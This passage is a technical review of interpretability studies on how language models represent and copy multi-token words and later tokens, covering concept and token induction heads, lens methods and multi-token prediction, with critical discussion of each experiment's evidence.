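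But the increases are very small. The strongest head in Llama-2-7b scores 0.0011, so it raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point. The next strongest head scores roughly a tenth as much. We would expect a small effect from one of the model's 1,024 heads, because all the others still respond to the corrupted text. The score shows only that a model can pass such information forward, not that it depends on it, because in ordinary copying the earlier "waxwing" is still in the text and the model can look up "ax" once it has written "w".

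A head could also raise the probability of the second token by copying a short list of upcoming tokens. Feucht and colleagues checked this by measuring the heads' effect on the second token of random sequences. Some heads had an effect, but in every model the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the heads copy meaningful units.

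As in the regeneration tests, familiarity could explain part of the difference, since a weak hint may be enough to favour the right token in a known name. The head's output may therefore not specify the whole word. If it indicated only that the word names a bird, the model could combine this with "w" to predict "ax". The output would then carry some of the word's meaning, but the model would still have to work out the spelling.

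The heads with the highest concept copying scores are mostly in the early to middle layers, while token induction heads are more scattered and more often in late layers. Concept copying and token copying scores are negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b, which suggests that they are separate functions. They may still have a common origin, since some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token copying scores earlier in training. This pattern is less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

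### Where the heads attend

A head that copies whole units should attend to a unit's last token, where the model has gathered information about the whole unit. To test this, Feucht and colleagues used prompts like the clean one but ended them just before the unit's second appearance. They measured how strongly each head attended from the end of the prompt to the last token of the unit's first appearance. They weighted attention by the size of the vector available for copying at each position, because heads often attend strongly to tokens from which they copy almost nothing.

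When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", its token induction heads attend to "window", the next token, and its concept induction heads attend to "ane", the word's last token. Across all heads in the model, the correlation between concept copying score and attention to the last token is 0.44, and the correlation between token copying score and attention to the next token is 0.63. Both correlations were significant in all four models.

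A correlation of 0.44 leaves most of the variation between heads unexplained. Attention to the end of a unit may also be spread over several tokens, because the model might treat "window" and "p" as a word before it reaches "ane". Some heads attend to both the next token and the last token of the unit. For example, the third-strongest token induction head in Llama-2-7b also attends to "ane". Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy whatever comes next, whether a token or a whole word.

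They do not test how a concept induction head finds the end of the unit. An ordinary induction head can find "window" because "window" directly follows the matching token. The token "ane" comes two positions later, so its hidden state would need some information about what came before the whole word. The earlier study of token erasure found that single-token names keep information about the token before them, but it did not establish this for longer units.

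### Removing the heads

The copying score identifies heads that can affect a unit's second token. To find out which tasks depend on these heads, Feucht and colleagues gave the model lists of ten words. In the translation task, a list of French words was followed by the English translations of the first nine, and the model had to supply the tenth. In other tasks, it had to give synonyms, antonyms, capitalized versions or exact copies, with the copying done on either English words or random tokens. The researchers ranked the heads by each score and ablated the highest-ranked ones by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text.

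In Llama-2-7b, removing concept induction heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms but had no effect on exact copying. Removing token induction heads harmed the copying of nonsense but did not affect tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy English words with either set of heads removed, as expected if it has two ways of copying them.

This pattern resembles a theory of how people read, in which one route goes directly from a written word to its meaning and another converts letters into sounds. Some people with brain injuries can use only the direct route. In a case from 1966, one such patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

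The ablations are good evidence that the two sets of heads have different functions, since general damage to the model would not produce opposite effects. They are weaker evidence about multi-token units, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if its first token was correct. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model has trouble starting the right word, but not whether the heads help to produce the second or third token.

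When Feucht and colleagues repeated the test with words of one, two and three tokens, removing the concept induction heads harmed the translation of single-token words too, though less than that of longer words. The heads seem to copy meanings in general, and the difference between meaning and tokens is clearest in multi-token words.

The results were less clear in the other models. Llama-3-8b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, but in OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harmed the copying of nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they note that Pythia was trained on far fewer tokens than the others (0.3 trillion compared with at least 2 trillion), so it may not have fully separated the two kinds of copying.

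### From copying to paraphrasing

Feucht and colleagues also let the models write freely after removing the 32 strongest token induction heads. Asked to repeat a long literary sentence, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase it. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", replaced "in many cases" with "many times" and left out "not without pleasure". Asked to repeat a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, Llama-3-8b instead wrote a single line of code that does the same thing.

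These are individual examples, and the researchers chose the number of heads to make the effect visible without stopping the copying altogether. The other three models did not produce a correct equivalent of the Python loop. Pythia-6.9b's version of the sentence was much further from the original, though the model copied more faithfully when the researchers removed only 16 heads.

If the paraphrases are typical, a copied meaning does not determine which tokens the model writes. The model can express the same meaning as "cases" or "times", and the token heads normally supply the exact wording. Some of the vectors that Morand and colleagues tested also preserved the meaning but not the wording, as when Phi-2 wrote "Yangon" for "Rangoon".

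### Writing a Spanish word's meaning in Chinese

Translation can test whether concept induction heads carry a meaning or a list of tokens. Feucht and colleagues adapted an experiment by Dumas and colleagues, who had shown in 2024 that models represent a word's meaning separately from its language. Each prompt contains five pairs of translated words followed by a new word to translate. Llama-2-7b has to translate the Spanish "niño" ("child") into Italian in one prompt and a different word from Japanese into Chinese in the other.

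The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads at the end of the Spanish–Italian prompt and inserted them at the end of the Japanese–Chinese prompt. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Feucht (2026) reports in the slides *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* that the patch produced the source concept in the target language almost 40 per cent of the time, close to the model's normal accuracy when translating from Japanese to Chinese. Patching also worked for other language combinations and in Llama-3-8b, though not equally well.

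The Chinese word uses different characters from "niño" and the Italian "bambino", so a list of either word's tokens would not be enough to produce it. The heads must carry something closer to the meaning, though it may still be tied to a particular language. Feucht and colleagues cite evidence that models' concepts lean towards English in some tasks, so the heads could be carrying something like the English word "child", which the model then translates into Chinese.

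The experiment is less informative about how the model writes the word's later tokens, because the researchers inserted the outputs again for every token the model generated. The model therefore received the source meaning again when it chose the second token of a Chinese word. The result doesn't show that inserting one vector once is enough for the model to write a whole word.

The repeated patch may resemble ordinary translation. "Niño" stays in the prompt, so concept heads can retrieve its meaning at every step, and the model can use the tokens it has already written to determine which one comes next. The model would then use a whole-word vector at every step without having to carry it forward from before the first token.

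A stricter experiment would insert the outputs only once, before the first token, and use pairs of words that begin with the same token, such as New York and New Orleans. If a single patch determined which ending the model wrote, that would be much stronger evidence than either the repeated patch or the small changes in probability that the copying score measures.

### The word and the task

To translate "niño", a model needs information about the word's meaning and the target language. Function vector heads seem to supply the information about the target language. Todd and colleagues identified these heads in 2024 by showing that the heads' outputs can transfer a task from one prompt to another. For example, if a prompt contains pairs of antonyms, the heads' outputs from that prompt can make the model produce antonyms in a new context.

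Feucht and colleagues patched function vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. Llama-2-7b then translated the original German word into English instead of Russian. The same patch from Spanish-to-Italian into Japanese-to-Chinese did not make it write Italian, so the effect depends on the languages. Removing function vector heads also made the model worse at translating words and producing synonyms and antonyms, as one would expect if it had lost the information about which task to perform.

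The two kinds of heads partly overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score is also by far the strongest function vector head, so a single head may perform both functions. Because the concept copying score in Llama-2-7b depends so much on this head, it would be useful to know which function raises the probability of the second token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads account for much of models' ability to learn a task from examples in a prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes this ability mainly to function vector heads. Many such tasks require a word that isn't in the prompt, so exact copying would be of limited use.

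A similar division appears when models translate whole sentences. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that help a model write in the right language and heads that help it preserve the sentence's meaning. Of the heads that ranked in the top 5 per cent for either role in Gemma-3-12B, only 13 per cent did so for both (a Jaccard index of 0.13). Adding the average outputs of about 1 per cent of heads from each group made the model translate about as well as it did with an explicit instruction.

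These averages come from many different sentences, so they can't contain the meaning of the sentence the model has to translate. They seem to make the model write something equivalent to the source. The meaning-preserving heads that Lasnier and colleagues found are therefore closer to function vector heads than to heads that carry the concept "child".

Models may also translate token by token. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) cites work that identified heads linking tokens in a source text to tokens in its translation, even when the two texts share no tokens. A model with such heads could return to the source for each part of a word, as well as retrieving the meaning of the whole word.

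### Two routes in other tasks

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the distinction between concept and token copying to pronouns. The models processed a text in which a technician thought he was having a bad day and a customer felt energetic because she had slept well, and then had to choose a pronoun for the technician. They could retrieve the technician together with his pronoun, "he", or repeat the most recent pronoun, "she".

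In some models, retrieving the right pronoun depended on a few heads. Removing 11 of them lowered the accuracy of OLMo-2-1B from 94 to 16 per cent and that of OLMo-2-7B from 80 to 16 per cent, while removing random heads had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. The heads that repeated the most recent pronoun were generally harder to isolate. Removing these heads made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B more accurate, which suggests that repeating the most recent pronoun competes with retrieving the right one.

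This supports the general idea of two routes. But the unit is an association between a person and a pronoun, and all the pronouns in the test are single tokens, so the study doesn't show whether the same heads copy multi-token words. Each ablation also used only 50 examples.

Copying by meaning may have a shorter range than copying exact tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that described an item without using any of its content words. The models answered at least nine in ten correctly when the item was a thousand tokens back, but almost none when it was 32,000 or more tokens back. The test did not isolate concept induction heads, so something else could have caused the failures.

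### Separating meaning from spelling

Concept induction heads can also help researchers read hidden states. An attention head multiplies the hidden state it attends to by two matrices, $V$ and $O$, before it adds the result to the current position. The product $OV$ determines what information the head copies. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

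$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h.$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $L$ extracts what these heads would copy from it. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues apply this "concept lens" to the last token of "cardinals". The output relates to sport, the Catholic Church or birds, depending on the prompt. A "token lens" built from token induction heads extracts information about how a word is written.

The researchers tested both lenses with word arithmetic. If hidden states encode the relation between countries and capitals consistently, then Athens minus Greece plus China should give a vector close to Beijing. With the concept lens, the closest word was correct 80 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for unmodified hidden states. The token lens was better for changes in spelling, such as coding minus code plus dance, which gives "dancing". Both lenses could turn singular nouns into plurals, but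 only the token lens worked for verb forms such as "search" and "searches", where the ending reflects grammar more than meaning.

These results support the view that the last-token vector contains both a word's meaning and its written form. They also show that the weights of heads identified through copying help separate meaning from form in words the model is only reading. The test was easier than recovering a word from the whole vocabulary, since the answer only had to be closer than the other words in the same task.

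The lenses do not divide the hidden state into two separate parts, because the concept lens's matrix $L$ uses all 4,096 dimensions to some extent. When the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions of $L$, accuracy stayed about the same, and the arithmetic did not improve. Most of the information needed for these tasks therefore fits into a much smaller space.

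## What the model encodes about later tokens before it outputs the first

When a model copies a word from earlier in the text, concept induction heads can pass on a little information about the word's second token before the model writes the first. The prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" contains no "New York City" to copy, so if the hidden state at "in" already encodes "York", the model must have retrieved it from what it learned in training. Pal and colleagues measured how well one can predict such later tokens from a single hidden state.

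### Looking ahead from one position

The researchers took hidden states from GPT-J-6B at individual positions in the Pile and tried to predict the model's output up to three tokens beyond the next one. In the phrase "in New York", for example, the next token after "in" is "New", and "York" is one token beyond it. They tested 1,000 positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the sample leans towards predictable text. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched GPT-J's own most probable token at the later position.

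Two of their methods are linear maps, trained on 100,000 positions. One goes straight from the hidden state to a score for each vocabulary token. The other predicts a later hidden state and then applies GPT-J's own output step. If $h_T^l$ is the hidden state at position $T$ after layer $l$, and $L$ is the last layer, the second map is

$$\hat{h}_{T+N}^{L} = f_\theta(h_T^l).$$

For "York", $N$ is 1, and the map has to turn the state at "in" into the final state that GPT-J will have at "New".

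The other two methods transplant the hidden state into a different prompt. The first used fixed, generic prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaced the hidden state at the prompt's last position with the state from "in" at the same layer. This could fail just because the prompt was unsuitable, so the researchers also trained a prompt of ten vectors for each layer, much as Morand and colleagues trained task vectors, while leaving GPT-J unchanged. Training adjusted these vectors to bring the model's prediction for the token after next as close as possible to its prediction in the original text.

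The learned prompt did best, predicting the token after next with more than 48 per cent accuracy. A baseline that used only word-pair frequencies reached 20.1 per cent. The table compares the methods at layer 14, where the learned prompt's accuracy peaked. The figures for the four methods combine separate results for short and long tokens, weighted by how common each kind was.

| Method | What it receives | Accuracy for the token after next |
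|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | The hidden state | 25% |
| Linear map to a later hidden state | The hidden state | 25% |
| Fixed prompt | The hidden state, a generic prompt and the next token | 20% |
| Learned prompt | The hidden state, a learned prompt and the next token | 49% |
| Word-pair baseline | The next token | 20.1% |

### How much "New" gives away

The middle column of the table contains a qualification that is easy to miss. In both transplant tests, the researchers added the intervening tokens to the prompt. To predict "York", GPT-J received the prompt with the transplanted state, followed by "New":

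$$\hat{y}_{M+1} = G\big([c_1, \dots, c_M, x_{T+1}] \,\|\, h_M^l := h_T^l\big).$$

Here $G$ is the model, $c_1, \dots, c_M$ is the prompt, $x_{T+1}$ is "New", and the part after the double bar denotes replacing the hidden state. The 48 per cent therefore does not measure how often the hidden state alone identifies "York".

At layer 14, the fixed prompts did no better than the word-pair baseline, which also gets "New" but has no hidden state. The learned prompt did much better, so the transplanted state probably contributes something, though not necessarily "York". The state at "in" contains at least the word "in" and probably some information about the topic. If it encoded only that the sentence gives the location of an American arena, GPT-J could use that to choose "York" over "Zealand" once it had "New". A baseline that predicted from "in New" would be fairer than one that uses "New" alone.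 It would also help to run the learned prompt with "New" and a hidden state from an unrelated text, a control that Pal and colleagues do not report.

The linear maps don't receive "New", so their 25 per cent is easier to interpret. But they could still predict "York" indirectly, by learning that a hidden state encoding "New" usually precedes "York". GPT-J is about to output the correct next token at every test position, so the hidden state must encode that token by the last layer and may well do so earlier. Word pairs alone give 20.1 per cent, so only about five percentage points clearly require another explanation, and general information about the context could account for those.

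The results by depth are also ambiguous. Accuracy for the next token was highest in the last layer, while the learned prompt's accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle layers. Pal and colleagues conclude that the middle layers encode the later tokens. However, a transplanted state can influence the prediction at "New" only through attention in the layers above it. A state inserted near the top of GPT-J has few layers above it, so accuracy for "York" would fall there even if the state still encoded that token.

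Accuracy also depended strongly on how confident the model was about its next token. For the token after next, the learned prompt was right 26 per cent of the time when confidence was below 30 per cent, and 95 per cent of the time when it was above 90 per cent. Pal and colleagues suggest trusting the method mainly when the model is confident. The text is probably also easiest to predict from a few words in those cases, but Pal and colleagues give no word-pair baseline for each level of confidence.

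Pal and colleagues turned the learned prompt into a display, called the Future Lens, that shows four predicted tokens for every hidden state in a text. For "Marty McFly from", the state at "from" in layer 25 gives "Back to the Future". Several earlier layers give sequences such as "Australia movie", followed by an opening quotation mark and "The". This would be odd if the model had continued from "Australia", but natural if it had instead received the real next token from the text, perhaps "the". Pal and colleagues don't specify which tokens the display feeds back to the model, so the model may have produced the full title partly because of the tokens it was given along the way.

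### Names compared with other text

Using the learned prompt, Pal and colleagues predicted later tokens about as accurately in multi-token names as in all text, or slightly less accurately. For names, accuracy was 44 per cent for the token after next, and 42 and 37 per cent for the two after that. If a model formed a vector for a whole name before writing it, the later tokens of names should be easier to predict than those of other text. Pal and colleagues conclude that information about later tokens is present broadly, not only for long names.

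This result fits the writing claim less well than any other in the study, and it counts against the idea that GPT-J looks ahead mainly by retrieving names as units. But the small difference means little, because the researchers do not report how many of the 1,000 positions involved names. If 100 did, an accuracy of 44 per cent would have a standard error of about five points.

There is also no separate word-pair baseline for names. The 44 per cent would be a larger gain than for text in general if word pairs predicted only 10 per cent of the later tokens in names, but a much smaller one if they predicted 35 per cent. Supplying the intervening tokens makes this baseline more important, because the first token of a well-known name is often enough to predict the second.

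The other text also contains units such as long words, idioms and familiar phrases, and a model might form vectors for these as well. The results by token type are only weak evidence that it does. When the hidden state came from a lowercase token with a space before it, the learned prompt was right 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 and 26.4 per cent for the linear maps. Pal and colleagues suggest that hidden states encode how to complete long words, in a form that only the model's own layers can decode. But this group of tokens also includes complete words such as "sense" and "tests". At lowercase tokens without a space before them, such as "ension", the learned prompt was right only 32.5 per cent of the time.

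The researchers do not specify where the names began. The claim about writing concerns a state before any part of the name, like the one at "in". Predicting "City" from the state at "New" would be a different test, because "New" is already part of the name. The subgroup results therefore can't rule out whole-phrase vectors for names, but they also don't support the view that names have a special role in looking ahead.

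### A lens that writes names

The learned prompt was trained on all kinds of text, so it might extract names poorly. Morand and colleagues built the Entity Lens with their task vectors, which they had trained specifically to write names. The lens generates a name from the hidden state at any position in a text.

In one example, Phi-2 is given the text "The City of Lights iconic landmark". At "Lights", the Entity Lens produces "Paris" from layer 26. At "landmark", it produces only "landmark" from layer 26, but "Eiffel Tower" from layer 32, the last. At "iconic", one word earlier, it produces a phrase beginning with "Eiffel Tower" from the last layer, while the logit lens shows only "E".

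The example shows what a single-token lens can miss. "E" could begin thousands of words, and nothing in the logit lens's output connects it to a tower. The prompt doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower either, so Phi-2 must have retrieved at least part of this from memory.

The hidden state may not contain the whole name. The task vector makes the model write a name whatever the state contains, and the model can use each token it writes to choose the next. If the state encoded only "E", Paris and the idea of a landmark, the model could still write "Eiffel Tower". The name also appears only in the last layer, where hidden states mostly encode the next token, as we would expect if the model were completing the name from its beginning.

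The same example shows that the lens readily produces names that are not in the vector. Before the first layer, the vector for "of" contains only that token, but the lens turns it into "the United States of America". It turns the vector for "The" into "U.S. News & World Report".

A sentence that leads to a less famous name would be a better test. If Phi-2 were about to write "San Marino" and the lens gave "San Francisco", the lens would be completing the first token. If it gave "San Marino", the hidden state would have to contain more than the first token, though the rest could still come from context. Morand and colleagues describe the lens as a preliminary demonstration and did not run this test.

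### Why later tokens might leave a trace

In the phrase "in New York", a model doesn't need "York" to predict "New", so it isn't obvious why its state at "in" should encode "York". *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes two explanations from other researchers. In pre-caching, the model computes information it doesn't need yet, for use at later positions. In the breadcrumbs account, the information it computes for the next token also happens to be useful for later ones.

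Either pre-caching or breadcrumbs could make "York" predictable from the model's state at "in". Training can favour pre-caching because later positions attend to earlier ones, so a change at "in" that helps the model predict "York" at "New" also reduces its error. With breadcrumbs, features such as "American city" help predict "New" and only incidentally help predict "York". A probe can't show which explanation is right, because it only measures whether the information is present.

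For some words, the next token depends on a later one. English has "a banana" but "an apple", so a model needs information about the following word to choose the article. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied this choice in small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

They first checked whether the vectors for individual tokens encode the sound a word begins with. They trained a linear classifier on ordinary cases such as "banana" and "apple", then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", where the spelling suggests the wrong article. It got all 41 exceptions right in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. When they removed the classifier's direction from the vectors, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation.

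They then made 500 artificial tokens that differed only along this direction. Each token stood for an object in a Chinese sentence, and the models had to translate the sentence into English, starting with "I saw". Moving a token from the consonant side to the vowel side shifted the models' preference from "a" to "an". The models had not been trained on these tokens, so they could not have memorised which article went with them.

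To find out how the information reaches the article, Kim and Lee applied the Future Lens method and a mapping in the opposite direction. They report that the hidden state from which the model predicts the article also encodes a prediction of the token after it, and that the model uses the sound of that predicted token to choose between "a" and "an". This goes further than the GPT-J results because the model uses the information about the later token.

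Choosing between "a" and "an" differs from the "New York" case because the model can't choose reliably without some knowledge of what follows. But it only needs to know how the next word begins. Before "unhappiness", the token "un" is enough, so choosing "an" gives the model no reason to represent the whole word. In the translation test, the object was also already in the Chinese sentence, where the model could attend to it.

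Models trained only to predict the next token seem to encode much less about later tokens than they could. Walker (2024), in *Future Token Prediction*, compared a small GPT-like model with one trained to predict the next eight tokens from a single vector at each position. Walker then trained probes on the last-layer states of both frozen models to predict up to five tokens ahead. The probes did considerably better on the model trained to predict eight tokens. The comparison may understate what the ordinary model encodes, because it covers only the last layer, and Pal and colleagues got their best results for later tokens from GPT-J's middle layers.

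### Adding positions for the missing tokens

Engineers are interested in later tokens because a model that can predict several at once can generate text faster. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary pretrained model the question "what is two plus two?" followed by placeholder tokens, and examined its predictions at the placeholders. The tokens of the correct answer, "two plus two equals four", were all among the 200 most probable. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict text at such positions, the correct tokens were among the top ten.

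Unlike GPT-J in the transplant tests, the model did not receive the intervening tokens. But each placeholder has its own position in every layer and can attend to the whole question, so the model may work out "four" at the placeholder without having encoded it in the state at the question mark. The result for the model without fine-tuning comes from a single example, and a token ranked 200th is far from a clear prediction.

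Samragh and colleagues got a more impressive result by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model to predict eight additional tokens. It wrote code and mathematics nearly five times as fast, and general chat about two and a half times as fast. The model checks the extra tokens against its ordinary predictions and keeps only those that match, so it can't gain speed from wrong guesses. The parameters added in fine-tuning are active only at the placeholders, so they don't change the hidden states at other positions. Those states must therefore contain enough information to work out several tokens ahead, though the added parameters may do much of the computation.

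Samragh and colleagues also added a small network that takes the previously chosen token into account, which helps the predicted tokens fit together. Without it, if "New York" and "Los Angeles" were both likely, separate predictions for the two positions could produce "New Angeles". The network would be less useful if the placeholders already encoded the same phrase, so this design offers no particular support for whole-phrase vectors.

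*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) needs no fine-tuning. It uses mask tokens to get predictions for several later positions from an unmodified model and arranges these predictions in a tree of possible continuations. It cites Pal and colleagues' findings as a reason to expect this to work. But this method also adds positions to the input, so its success doesn't show that one state at the end of the prompt encodes the whole continuation.

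### Concepts without a token of their own

The logit lens shares its restriction to single tokens with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect what the model outputs at that position and at later ones. For each layer $l$, the researchers averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

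$$J_l = \operatorname{mean}_{s \geq t}\; \frac{\partial h_s^L}{\partial h_t^l}.$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$, and $h_s^L$ is the last layer's state at the same or a later position $s$. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_l$ and then applying the output step gives a ranking of the tokens that the state tends to make more likely, now or later.

Because the J-lens includes later positions, it could in principle show both "New" and "York" at the word "in". But it would list them as two entries, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model represents them as one name. In the researchers' examples, "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and blackmail appears only as "black" and "ext". The researchers add that a concept without its own token might not appear at all, even if the model represents it as a single direction.

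They therefore developed an extension called the template lens. Claude, the company's own model, wrote short passages for each of about 12,700 common words. Each passage stopped just before the word would naturally appear and never used the word itself. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of the passages for a word $w$ to get $\mu_w$, and computed

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

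where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all the passages, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. The resulting vector is the direction that best distinguishes places where the model is about to write $w$ from places where it is about to write something else. It thus comes from the position that matters for the writing claim, before the word's first token.

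The template lens can detect multi-token concepts. It gave "blackmail" where the J-lens gave "black". On 126 questions that required an unspoken intermediate concept of one to four tokens, the J-lens did much worse on longer concepts, while the template lens's performance stayed roughly constant. Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. When they swapped the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not have this effect.

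This experiment is good evidence that one direction in a hidden state can represent a name that has no token of its own. Changing the direction changes the answer, which is evidence that the model uses it. But the answer is a nationality, so the model never has to write "Tchaikovsky", and the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also use this direction to produce the later tokens of the name.

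The lens has other weaknesses. Like some trained probes, it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers, where one would expect an intermediate step. In the last layer, the lens's top ten words included the one the model was about to write only 67 per cent of the time. The researchers also had to choose the words in advance. They worked mainly with large commercial models, so smaller ones like GPT-J may behave differently.

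A second extension, the oracle lens, works with any phrase, not just those on a fixed list. The researchers trained one model to turn a phrase into an approximate template vector. They then trained another to propose phrases whose vectors, weighted and added together, approximate a given hidden state. In the blackmail example, the lens's four-token phrases include "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". At most positions the phrases resemble the text that comes next, but at full stops and line breaks they often read like comments on the situation.

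Since a language model writes these phrases, it might add words that the hidden state doesn't encode, much as the Entity Lens can complete a name. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less likely here than with similar methods, because the model that turns phrases into vectors stays fixed while the model that writes them is trained. But on average, the phrases account for only 31 per cent of the variation in the hidden states. A phrase could also score well mainly because one of its words fits. Replacing the last word of a phrase and measuring how much worse the match becomes would show whether the hidden state specifies the whole phrase.

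## How the remaining tokens of a phrase are produced

A hidden state can contain hints of several later tokens, but the model outputs only one token at a time. The output step scores each token $w$ as $u_w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the last layer's hidden state and $u_w$ is the token's output vector. Since "New York City" has no output vector of its own, the final layers have to turn any whole-phrase vector from the middle layers into a state that gives "New" a high score.

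### From the first token to the second

The result of this conversion, the final state at "in", affects the rest of the text only through the token it selects. Later positions can attend to the earlier layers' states at "in", but not to the final state, because there is no further layer in which to do so.

At "New", the text so far shows how much of the name has been written, but the model must either carry forward from "in" which name it is writing or recompute it. The same is true at "York". By then, the model may also have copied a whole-phrase vector from "in" to "New", so it could retrieve the vector from either position.

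The 2022 study that reported early neurons for words such as "Libertarian" also found late-layer neurons that seem to do the reverse. One neuron in the last layer of a model fires on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers". Another fires on "n" and makes "app" more likely, the second token of "nappies". The models had a modified activation function that makes individual neurons easier to interpret.

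If $k$ is the pattern a neuron responds to and $d$ is the vector it adds when it fires, then, leaving out normalisation, the neuron raises the score of "rag" by

$$\phi(k \cdot h_{\text{st}})\,(u_{\text{rag}} \cdot d),$$

where $h_{\text{st}}$ is the hidden state at "st" as it enters the feed-forward part and $\phi$ is the activation function. A neuron that responded to "st" alone would promote "rag" in every word beginning with that token. The team describes such neurons as extra vocabulary entries that are available only when the preceding tokens meet certain conditions. The neuron must therefore also respond to something that attention has brought to "st".

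That could be a vector for "stragglers", formed before the model wrote "st". It could also be more general information, such as the text being about soldiers falling behind on a march, which might be enough to choose "rag" after "st". The team favours the first interpretation and describes these neurons as decoding a word that the model already represents, though it calls its picture of the late layers very preliminary. But the neuron fires only after the first token, and under either interpretation some step must combine that token with information from the context, so these neurons are weak evidence for either. Changing the hidden state just before "st" and measuring the neuron's response would be more informative.

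### Names that begin with the same token

Shared first tokens create a difficulty for the simplest version of the writing claim, in which the model settles on a name and then spells it out. Suppose a sentence about a concert tour ends in "in", and the model gives Los Angeles a probability of 0.4, New York 0.3 and New Orleans 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) The most probable name is Los Angeles, but the most probable first token is "New", with 0.5. A model that always outputs the most probable token will start with "New" and then has to continue with

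$$P(\text{York} \mid c, \text{New}) = \frac{P(\text{New York} \mid c)}{P(\text{New} \mid c)} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6,$$

where $c$ is the text up to "in". A vector that represented only Los Angeles would be of no help here.

Chat systems often sample the next token at random from the model's probabilities, after the last layer has run. The hidden states at "in" are the same whether the next token is "Los" or "New", so they can't encode which one will be drawn. If the model carries anything forward from "in", it has to be a vector that covers several names, and the sampled token then determines which one applies.

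The simple version may still be right where one name is far more likely than the others, as after "Madison Square Garden is located in". Even there, the model has to be able to continue with a different name if the sampler picks an unlikely token. If the sampler picked "Los", for example, a vector for New York City that overrode the written text would produce "Los York".

### Giving the model a token for the whole word

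If a model represents a word before writing it, it might output the word in one step once the vocabulary has a token for it. The vocabulary entries that Kaplan and colleagues added to Llama-2-7b in *From Tokens to Words* make this testable, because each has an output vector as well as an input vector.

To make an output vector for a word, the researchers took the hidden state $r$ at the word's last token, from the earliest layer at which the model could repeat the word. They then applied a rotation-like map $T$, fitted on existing tokens, that turns hidden states from that layer into output vectors. Finally, they added a trained correction:

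$$\hat{u} = T r, \qquad u = \hat{u} + W\hat{u}.$$

The matrix $W$ starts at zero and is the same for all new words. A second matrix corrects the input vectors in the same way. Training these two matrices on 20 million tokens took at most half an hour on one graphics processor.

The researchers tested the expanded model on English Wikipedia (WikiText-103), biomedical abstracts (PubMed) and Arabic Wikipedia. The table covers only places where one of the new words comes next. The last row shows the baseline that averages the vectors of a word's tokens.

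| Model and what counts as correct | WikiText-103 | PubMed | Arabic Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, the word's first token | 32.2% | 28.0% | 41.3% |
| Expanded model, the new token | 17.1% | 18.0% | 40.2% |
| Expanded model, either of these | 28.4% | 25.9% | 41.4% |
| Averaging baseline, the new token | 7.1% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

In Arabic, the model used the new token almost every time it started a new word correctly. In English Wikipedia text, it used the new token in about 60 per cent of such cases and the old first token in the rest.

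The gap between 32.2 and 17.1 per cent makes the English result look worse than it is, because the original model had an easier task. It only had to predict the first token, so "un" counts as correct before "unhappiness" even if the model gave "unlikely" a higher probability. A new token for "unhappiness" takes that word's share of the probability away from "un". If "un" then drops below "sadness", the expanded model gets both "un" and "unhappiness" wrong, although the probabilities it gives to whole words have not changed. A fairer comparison would count how often the original model completes the whole word.

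Word frequency could account for much of the difference between the languages. The researchers added Arabic words only if they appeared at least 50 times in the test text, compared with five times for PubMed and once for WikiText-103. The Arabic words were therefore relatively common, so the model probably saw them more often while the researchers trained the correction.

### Could the new token just imitate the first?

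A new token's output vector might predict a word correctly without representing the whole word. Suppose the vector for "unhappiness" were the vector for "un" scaled up slightly. The new token would score higher than "un" whenever "un" had a positive score. The model would then predict "unhappiness" correctly about as often as it used to predict "un" there, but it would also predict "unhappiness" in place of "un" when the next word was "unlikely" or any other word that begins with that token.

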